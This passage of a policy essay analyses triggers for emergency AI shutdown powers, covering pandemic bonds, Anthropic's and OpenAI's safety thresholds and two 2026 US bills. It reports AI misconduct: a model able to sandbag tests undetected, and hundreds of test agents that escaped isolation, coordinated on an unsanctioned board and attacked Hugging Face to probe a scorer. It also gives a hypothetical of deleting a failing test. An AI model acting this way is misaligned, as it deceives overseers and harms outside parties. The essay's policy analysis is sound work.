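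| Rule | Real emergencies that trigger action | Harmless cases that trigger action | Average cost per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 51 percent | 0.1 percent | 48 |
| Any two of the three | 90 percent | 2.8 percent | 13 |
| Any one | 99 percent | 27 percent | 28 |

The last column is based on one case in 100 being real, with the harm of a needless action again set at 1 and that of a miss at 99. Requiring two of the three conditions is by far the best rule here. Requiring all three is the worst, though it may look the most careful.

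In practice, trigger conditions are rarely independent. An epidemic that kills more people is also more likely to cross a border, so requiring both usually excludes fewer real emergencies than it would if they were independent. The Congo outbreak was an exception. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank pandemic bond instrument fails in COVID-19 response* (2020) cites an estimate by Clare Wenham, a health policy researcher, that only 2 of 60 past outbreaks would have released the money. Such a low rate is not necessarily a fault in insurance against rare disasters, but anyone selling the bonds as a fast response to outbreaks should have mentioned it.

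A trigger that requires both a minimum death count and continued growth can also fail when deaths accumulate slowly, because growth may have stopped by the time the count is high enough. Responders who slow an epidemic at their own expense could therefore disqualify a country from help.

Madhav and colleagues recommend testing a draft trigger against past and simulated events, including some that should not set it off. They also warn against designing for the most recent disaster. The Bank had in mind the 2014 Ebola epidemic, which spread across several countries, but the next large Ebola outbreak stayed almost entirely in one. There are few past AI emergencies to test against, so a parliament would have to rely mostly on simulated ones.

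### Numbers, standards, lists and steps

A number is only one way to write a trigger. AI developers' own safety policies and the bills of 2026 use several others.

| Type of trigger | Speed | Manipulation | Surprises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number, such as 250 deaths | Immediate once the figures arrive, which can take weeks | Whoever supplies the figures can alter them or stay just under the limit | Misses dangers that the drafters didn't think to measure |
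| A broad standard, such as "a serious threat" | As fast as the official wants | The official can stretch the words or refuse to apply them | Covers almost anything |
| A list of events plus "or a comparable danger" | Fast for listed events, slower for others | Officials can push doubtful cases through the last clause | Covers new events that resemble the listed ones |
| Graded steps, each with its own condition | Fast for mild measures | Officials can treat one step as a reason for the next | Lets officials start before they understand the danger |

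A numerical trigger can be slower than a committee, even though people usually choose numbers for speed. The WHO declared an international emergency over COVID-19 on January 30, 2020, and the bonds triggered 77 days later. The Pandemic Fund, a newer program at the World Bank, relies on judgment instead. Under its *Emergency Financing Procedures* (2025), the fund's board must meet within three weeks of a WHO declaration to decide whether to act; the declaration itself releases no money automatically.

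In 2026 Ebola returned to the Congo. The WHO declared an emergency on May 17, and the fund's board had approved grants by June 2, according to allAfrica (2026). The old bonds would not have paid out at that stage, since the WHO (2026) knew of only two confirmed cases in Uganda on May 19. Approval was quick, but countries still had to request the grants, and the fund's procedures allow up to five more weeks for a project to apply to redirect its money and get an answer. The Independent Panel complained in *Emergency Financing for the Ebola Outbreak* that money in general was not reaching the front line fast enough.

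Numerical triggers can still be manipulated. Madhav and colleagues suggest that a government expecting a payout might make only a half-hearted effort to control an epidemic, though they think a payout could also encourage it to look harder for cases. An AI developer could avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations by keeping each training run just below it. Officials who apply a standard may also have interests of their own. The WHO received some of the money that the Bank's program paid out, so if its declaration had triggered the bonds, critics could have accused it of declaring an emergency to get paid.

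The bonds show that people may not know exactly what they have agreed to even when a trigger is numerical. The growth formula was so hard to reproduce that outsiders could not easily check it. Euromoney updated its article *When will coronavirus Covid-19 trigger the World Bank's pandemic bond* three times between March 5 and 11, 2020, as the terms became clearer. If financial journalists struggle to work out whether a trigger applies, voters can't give meaningful consent to it. They would probably learn more from a plain list of events.

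The formula for false alarms supports graded steps, because it justifies less harmful measures on weaker evidence. Suppose a needless shutdown of a widely used model does 20 units of harm and a justified one prevents 80. The minister should then wait until the danger is at least 20 percent likely. If sending inspectors does 1 unit of harm when needless and prevents 49 when justified, she should send them once the danger is at least 2 percent likely. The law should let her go straight to a shutdown when the evidence is strong, because having to try each step in turn would delay an urgent response.

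Madhav and colleagues think the cash window was an effective remedy for outbreaks the trigger missed, and the Congo outbreak supports them. A drafter can't copy it unchanged into a law that restricts people, because a committee that misjudges an outbreak only wastes money, while a minister with an open-ended clause could wrongly halt a company's work. A catch-all clause in the Training Suspension Act should therefore allow less than the main trigger. It might let the minister order the developer to keep its saved copies and admit inspectors for a week, while parliament decides whether to let her do more.

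## AI developers' safety thresholds and what happened when models reached them

A parliament has few past AI emergencies to test a draft trigger against, but it can study the triggers that AI developers wrote for themselves. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, have published lists of dangerous capabilities and promised stricter precautions if their models acquire them. No voters or legislators agreed to these rules, and the companies can change them. But models have since reached some of the thresholds, so there is a record of how each company responded. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, policies of this kind also became a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

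### How a company measures a capability

These rules are if-then commitments. As Karnofsky (2024) describes them, they include a promise to delay a model if the protections it needs aren't ready. His introduction to the idea, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), presents them as a way to prepare for catastrophic risks without slowing technology unnecessarily. He thought no model of the time could pose such risks, so a company could make the promise well before it became hard to keep.

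OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains how the company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that improves itself. In each field, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a threshold. They test a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, since a determined attacker might get past the refusals. If the results leave doubt, outside specialists may also examine the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject. A board committee oversees the leaders.

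Showing that a model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. OpenAI treats every result as a minimum, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model. A small test can also miss a capability. Suppose a model succeeds in 14 percent of its attempts to break into a certain kind of system. It would fail 20 tests in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.86²⁰), and the testers might conclude that it can't break in at all. An attacker who tried the model once on each of 20 such systems would have a 95 percent chance of getting into at least one.

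A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, which the company released in September 2026, could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. This doesn't show that Astra would do so unprompted, but it makes a low score less reassuring.

### Anthropic acts before it is sure

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each with its own protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

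In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level, ASL-3, for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, the policy required the stricter standard for any model that had reached the threshold or that Anthropic had not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic applied the protections without having determined whether Opus 4 needed them. They were meant to make it harder to misuse the model, chiefly to develop weapons, and harder to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic had begun preparing them in advance, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

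In this case Anthropic's conduct matched its promise well. But it could still release the model, so the episode tested only the promise to add safeguards, not the much more expensive promise to pause.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of changing one of its original commitments. A commenter accepted this but asked whether Anthropic had technically broken any commitment, since it was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having found that it was one. A company that acts on suspicion can take precautions without triggering other duties that depend on a formal finding. A law that allows provisional action should therefore also set a deadline for the certifier to reach a finding.

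### Dropping the pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, and dropped the original pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

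Anthropic dropped its promise to stop partly because its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. The company could not say, for example, whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is a poor reason to drop the promise, because it could equally be a reason to stop sooner. Anthropic's concern about competition is a better reason, because the public may be no safer if a careful developer pauses while a careless one continues.

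Karnofsky, by then at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset by the move away from "binding ourselves to the mast", but pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He is right about what the policy said. By Elster's definition, it was never a precommitment, because it removed none of Anthropic's options. It did put the company's reputation at stake, but only to the extent that people believed the promise was firm.

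In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a list of complaints about Anthropic, including the loss of its commitment to slow or stop. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, responded by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as delaying a model called Mythos. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thinks circumstances sometimes forced the company to make them. Amodei's list is evidence that the company will make sacrifices, but it doesn't address the complaint that nobody can now hold the company to making them in future.

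In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes risk reports and a "roadmap" of safety goals with target dates. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it paid to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished this work in October 2026, almost three months early. This is progress, but Anthropic chose the goal and judged its own success, and missing the date would not have stopped the development or release of any model.

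The thresholds kept changing. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's policy lists nine versions in less than three years, five of them from 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. Some revisions may well have been improvements, but frequent changes make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the company has kept its commitments.

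On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold of AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it told US securities regulators that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company. A law that imposed duties when a developer met this threshold would therefore have applied that week, but a law that imposed them only when a model met it would not have.

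Nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on November 30. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, he said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of safety first. The delay counts against the view that only a firm rule can produce caution, but Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and Amodei himself asked for regulators who could block training.

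### OpenAI and the first Critical model

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. OpenAI was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

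OpenAI had therefore specified a trigger but not the response to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed this out at the time. Another posting of the critique objected that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI hadn't said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It gave further accounts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18 and in *Path to Astra* (2026) on September 1, when it designated Astra its first Critical model.

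| What the 2025 framework called for | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|
| An updated framework before any model reached Critical (OpenAI wrote that it "expected" to do this) | On August 18 it was still planning the update |
| A halt to further development until it had specified Critical-standard safeguards | It paused Astra work that fell short of its new security controls and continued some of the rest. It held back its largest planned training run until August 28 |
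| Safeguards during development | It isolated Astra's test environments, encrypted saved copies and monitored all work in which Astra used tools |
| Safeguards before release that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | On September 1 it judged that it had them. It released Astra two days later but limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers |

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on when the duty to halt began. If it began only with a formal finding, OpenAI never had to halt, because it had the safeguards by September 1. If it began when OpenAI thought the model might be Critical, the company only partly halted during the 25 days it spent working out what the safeguards should be. OpenAI's posts give no sign that it delayed the finding until the safeguards were ready, but the framework would have allowed this. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have closed that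 gap, because doubt about whether a model had reached the threshold was enough to trigger it. A company might be less willing to adopt such a rule if it required a full halt.

The largest interruption may have resulted from a security incident rather than from a model reaching the threshold. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after agents running on another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. A break-in is easier to recognize than a capability, but some harm has been done by the time anyone can respond. A law could use both triggers, requiring safeguards when a model reaches a certain capability and allowing a halt after an incident.

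The evidence for the September finding also shows how much judgment it takes to apply a threshold that looks precise. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of the answers, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra used two flaws that were previously unknown. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system. But the definition requires "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* had described the lower level, High, as including working zero-day attacks on "well-defended systems", which is not obviously different. OpenAI chose the stricter rating, which seems right, but another certifier could have chosen High based on the same results.

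The safeguards were imperfect too. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. About one in 12 got past the model, although OpenAI had further filters behind it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could also wrongly stop ordinary users' work that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

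Two months later, OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to vetted customers only. It had built the model to find and exploit security flaws. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports the company's claim that the model had helped develop working exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. OpenAI was passing critical findings to the people who could fix them, so the release may have made the public safer. However, a reader of the 2025 framework would have expected development to stop at the Critical level, and by November 2026 OpenAI was instead releasing a model at that level to selected customers.

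### Rules that their author can change

OpenAI called its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document", and the 2025 revision removed one of its triggers, a Critical threshold for models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that other policies would deal with it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this "entirely unpersuasive". He agreed that much of the problem needs a society-wide response, but didn't think that excused OpenAI.

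OpenAI also weakened its promise of outside checks. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary of the company's 2023 framework, records a promise that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. By 2025, the company promised outside evaluation only if it thought a release warranted it, and when "available and feasible".

A better way to allow for change is to state the conditions in advance. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, but it has to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI still decides whether these conditions are met, but outsiders at least know which conditions to ask about.

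A law could remove much of the competitive pressure behind these revisions, because it would bind rivals in the same country equally. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds so that careful companies don't lose out commercially. A national law wouldn't bind foreign developers. Mathur says the gap between American and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months, so American companies could probably delay for six weeks without losing their lead, but a long halt would be harder to defend.

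Parliament would also have to revise its rules, since tests go out of date quickly. A statute that named the test on which Astra scored 100 percent would have been useless by September. Parliament could describe the dangerous capability in the statute and let the certifier choose the tests, provided he published each change. Any change that loosened a threshold could apply only to models whose training had not yet begun. A developer or minister who wanted to exempt a particular model would then have to get the threshold loosened before knowing what the model could do.

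OpenAI's rule for monitoring alerts may be the most useful one in these documents. If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The Training Suspension Act has the opposite default, because the minister can do nothing if the director is still unsure when his 72 hours run out. Parliament could instead require the developer to keep all saved copies of the model and admit inspectors until the director decides.

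## Bills that would create emergency powers over frontier AI

On July 23, 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let a cabinet secretary halt a frontier model in an emergency. Only Congress could change these laws once they were enacted, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety policy at any time. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Most of the *FRONTIER Act* concerns safety plans, audits and incident reports, and its emergency power is in section 8.

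| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A listed incident "has occurred" | A model presents "an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting an under secretary whom he appoints |
| Models covered | Systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
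| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it the year before | Any that has trained such a model or begun to |
| Permitted orders | Proportionate action, from suspending one account to a full shutdown | Suspending or restricting development, deployment or internal use |
| Time limit | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, which the Secretary can renew |
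| Courts | A federal appeals court, at once | A federal district court, usually only after a final order |
| Congress | Receives a report | Receives each order within three days |
| Penalty for disobeying | Up to $20 million a day | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to ten years in prison if willful |

### An event or a risk

Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can act only after determining that a "covered incident" has happened. One kind of incident is interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down. Another is conduct that the developer or operator didn't intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. A third is a system hiding a capability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it. The last is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or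 operator didn't intend.

This trigger lets the Secretary act only after a listed event has happened, not on a forecast. If a developer discovered that a chatbot already on sale could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, the Secretary could not yet act. But one of the listed events, a loss-of-control scenario, requires no minimum harm. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing a goal nobody intended, which might be enough to qualify. A court might read the term more narrowly, since the bill's examples include a system that gains access to its own weights. If it didn't, the main limit on the Secretary would be that an order must be proportionate to the incident.

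The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before any harm occurs. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

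This harm threshold is high, but the disaster can be far off. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so only the risk itself has to be present or impending. Suppose a model could help a terrorist group build a weapon that would take two years to finish. The risk is foreseeable and exists today, so on a literal reading the Secretary could suspend the model today, even though Congress would have two years to vote. The usual reason for letting an official decide alone is that the legislature can't meet in time. That reason would apply if the definition were limited to harm that might occur within a few weeks.

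The two bills also define covered models differently. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary can raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by regulation but can't lower it. The escaped model of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which the Training Suspension Act could not stop, would therefore stay outside the power however dangerous such models became.

The Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars instead. If a dollar rents enough cloud computing for 10¹⁸ operations, $100 million buys 10²⁶. If prices then halve, the threshold rises to 2 × 10²⁶ without anyone deciding to change it. Homeland Security could correct this, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions of covered companies and covered technology every year. But Congress would then be voting for a power over whichever companies the department later chose to include.

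The revenue test requires a company to have earned $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular system, a model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, and the department would have no power over it until at least the following January. The drafters probably meant to count everything a company earns from systems of this size, and they could easily change the wording to say so.

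### The breach of Hugging Face

Twelve days before the two bills appeared, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test of their ability to exploit security flaws. In August, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behavior. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

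The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and told the public the next day.

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied to this incident. An incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking a test. The bill also applies only to companies that offer their technology to third parties, and OpenAI had not released this model. Broadband Breakfast listed whether the bill would cover such an incident as an open question.

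Government lawyers could dispute both points. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and the agents were no longer in one once they were inside another company's systems. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's test was clearly structured. On the second point, OpenAI might count as a covered company whichever of its systems misbehaved, because it sells other large models. If the government won both arguments, it wouldn't have to prove any particular amount of damage, because agents that attack an outside company during a test are presumably pursuing a goal their developer didn't intend.

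The exemption has a sensible purpose, since developers need to provoke bad behavior in the laboratory and might do so less if every success could bring a shutdown order. The drafters seem to have assumed that tests would stay in the laboratory. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so they could not have known that a test had just escaped. Events can quickly make a trigger outdated, as happened here before anyone introduced the bill. Congress could fix it by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the controlled environment.

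The FRONTIER Act fits the breach better in one respect, because section 8 covers a company's internal use of a model and has no exemption for testing. But as far as is publicly known, the break-in injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. To meet the Act's harm threshold, the Secretary would have had to argue, based on what the agents had done, that they might go on to cause much greater harm.

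He could have made a reasonable case, since hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and the next target might have been a hospital network. OpenAI could have answered that the agents were seeking information about a test and that it had already moved to contain them. Both sides could have cited the words "foreseeable and material", and the bill does not specify how likely the harm must be.

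Neither bill would have prevented the attack, which ended at least a week before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. An order could only have prevented a repeat. To prevent one, the government needs to hear about an incident quickly, but the Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it. By OpenAI's account of when it found out, it could have waited until August 4 to report the attack. The European Union's code of practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

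Supporters of the FRONTIER Act drew different lessons from the breach. Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, used it to argue for disclosure, saying in a statement published by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that such incidents shouldn't "stay behind closed doors". A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted Congress to add requirements for containing AI systems, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Of the proposed remedies, containment addresses the cause most directly, because better isolation might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face.

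### Who makes the finding

In both bills, the official who uses the power also certifies that its trigger has been met. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and doesn't need their agreement. The Secretary also doesn't have to explain why they rejected the advice, whereas a minister would have to under the compromise suggested by the Canadian case.

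The Secretary must put the finding for a final order in writing, with the facts and reasons behind it. He must also prepare a technical assessment if he has published methods for making such findings, but section 8 does not require him to publish any. A secretary who wants more discretion therefore has a reason not to publish methods, although methods written when there is no emergency would be the best protection against an expedient finding.

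In the Training Suspension Act, the closest equivalent to the director is an auditor. The largest developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years, would have to retain an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. If the auditor determined that a model's risks were not acceptably controlled and that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would not have to act on a referral and could act without one.

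Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the use of licensed auditors because it avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. That deals well with the problem of tests going out of date, but it helps less in an emergency. The duty to refer covers only the largest developers, and the 72-hour deadline starts when the auditor reaches a conclusion, so an auditor could hesitate for a month without missing it.

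The auditor's standard also differs from the Secretary's in that auditors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, while the Secretary's finding concerns only the risk. He could lawfully suspend a model that hospitals depend on without considering the effect on their patients. He could also choose a narrower order, because section 8 lets him restrict only certain users, purposes or means of access.

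The Kill Switch Act does better on this point. It requires proportionate action, which lets the Secretary of Homeland Security start with a single account. When writing rules on what companies must be able to do, the department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to plan for moving dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

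The same bill addresses how officials would carry out a shutdown, a problem that Colgan and colleagues thought most proposals neglect. Companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the whole system down. After an order, they would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records and tell users how the order affected them, and the department would check that they had obeyed. Keeping the weights makes a mistaken order easier to reverse. But a company's switch works only on computers the company controls, so it would do little about a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

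### Forty-five days without a judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists to serve a provisional order on a developer. Before serving the order, he must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he decides there is no time.

The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it waits until that day, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. He must show the developer the information he relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but a hearing officer he chooses can run the hearing. The provisional order ends on April 15, after 45 days, unless he has replaced it with a final one. If the developer asks on the first day, the provisional order ends by April 7, because it lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision.

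A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14. The Secretary could then renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but would need to make a new finding for each renewal. Three renewals would keep the model suspended for more than a year. Unlike the extensions in Ackerman's scheme, the renewals would not need a vote in Congress.

No court can review the provisional order until there is a final one, except to hear a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. The drafters presumably wanted to keep a judge from lifting an order while an escaped model was still spreading. But judges can move quickly, and the bill requires the court to set a timetable within ten days of a suit over a final order.

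A worse consequence, which the drafters may not have intended, is that the time for court review never comes if the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse without issuing a final one. He could shut down a company's main product for 45 days on weak evidence, and no judge would decide whether the statute had allowed it. Canada's courts did rule on the emergency of 2022, though their first ruling took almost two years. Congress could keep the ban on early injunctions and still let a developer sue after a provisional order ends.

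The bill contains a sensible rule against restarting the clock, which the War Powers Resolution lacks. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. An order also follows the model into modified versions, and into later models trained largely on its output, so a developer can't escape by giving it a new name. But the Secretary decides whether the facts are different, and the ban on court review appears to protect the second provisional order as well as the first. (Another clause lets developers sue over action that doesn't comply with the section, so judges would have to decide which clause prevails.)

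The Kill Switch Act has the opposite faults. A company can go to the federal appeals court in Washington as soon as it receives an order, and has 60 days to do so. It also has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as refused, whereas Rasser wanted orders to lapse when officials missed a deadline.

More seriously, an order under this bill has no end date. The bill doesn't require a new finding to keep the order in force or specify when the Secretary must lift it. A court could strike down an order that was unjustified from the start, but it would have a harder time striking down one that was justified when issued and is no longer needed. A law that combined this bill's early court access with the other bill's time limits would be better than either.

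A company might also decide to disobey, so the penalties matter. At $20 million a day, fines under the Kill Switch Act would take 25 days to equal a year's revenue from the system of a company that only just met the Act's revenue test. Fines under the FRONTIER Act would take 500 days to equal the revenue of the largest class of developer, so the threat of prison probably deters those companies more.

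### What Congress and the public would learn

Under the FRONTIER Act, four congressional committees would receive each order and the reasons for it within three days, as well as a report every six months. The committees could hold hearings and criticize an order, but if the Secretary wanted to keep it, Congress could end it only by passing a law, which the president could veto.

The public would learn less, because the Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders. People would notice if a popular chatbot stopped working, but not if an order stopped a company from using an unreleased model internally, which is the sort of order the Hugging Face breach might have called for. If that order lapsed after 45 days, they might never hear of it, and so couldn't make the later public judgment that Gross relies on. The Kill Switch Act doesn't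 have this gap for models on sale, because companies must notify their users.

Members of Congress may become better able to judge these orders themselves. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a new House caucus on AI safety, co-chaired by Moran, that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents quickly and advise on the response. The caucus would be useful when an order arrived, but a caucus can't compel a department to show it the evidence.

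Neither bill has a sunset clause for the power itself, so either, if passed, would be a standing authorization like the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force. That seems a mistake, because the bills' definitions were hard to apply to an event that happened the same month they were introduced.

### The June letter and the ban on other routes

In June, the Commerce Department had already barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, using export controls rather than a law made for the purpose. The FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to the Commerce Secretary, whose officials wrote the letter to Anthropic.

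Section 8 would have allowed a similar order, because it lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular categories of people. The order would have had to describe the danger, the conditions for lifting the restriction and any fix that would satisfy the government. Rozenshtein had called the June letter "standardless", and these requirements address that complaint fairly well.

The bill's procedures would not have answered everyone's objections. Fable 5, one of the two models, was back in public use after 18 days, and under the bill's timetable the department might not have finished Anthropic's hearing by then. Only the developer can ask for a hearing. The customer who told a court in June that losing access was destroying its business could not have got a hearing or gone to court under the bill. A widely used model can have many thousands more users than its developer has employees. Those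 users have done nothing wrong, so an emergency law should let them ask for an exception.

The FRONTIER Act would make its section 8 the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Another law could authorize such restrictions only if it expressly referred to section 8.

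This directly addresses what happened in Britain, where ministers used an older law with weaker safeguards instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. It also means a secretary can't avoid the time limits and written findings by using a different statute.

But whether the ban applies depends on the reason officials give. In June, they could have said they were controlling the export of sensitive technology rather than preventing a catastrophe. Courts would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, and judges are often reluctant to question the executive's motives on national security. Oddly, the ban would also leave officials freer to act against smaller dangers. An official who expected 60 deaths would have to use section 8 with all its limits, while one who expected 40 could avoid those limits by using any existing law that applied, because the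 danger would fall below the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

Congress could write a better rule that applies the 45-day limit, the duty to give reasons and the duty to report to Congress to any federal order that suspends a frontier model for safety or security reasons, whichever law officials cite. Officials could still use other powers for dangers that section 8 doesn't cover, but they couldn't avoid these requirements by citing a different law.

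A president might also claim that the Constitution itself gives him power to stop an attack on the country by an AI system, and that Congress can't take it away. Presidents have made similar claims about the use of force for decades. The clause would at least keep him from arguing that Congress had authorized the action.

The ban doesn't apply to the states. The bill's other limits on state power concern transparency, audits and incident reports, and none of these obviously covers an emergency shutdown. A state could therefore create its own power to halt a model, as California officials proposed in November, and use it when the Commerce Secretary had decided not to act. Developers would probably argue that a federal emergency power preempts state ones. Congress should settle the question in the bill's text before an emergency occurs.

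### Europe and Britain

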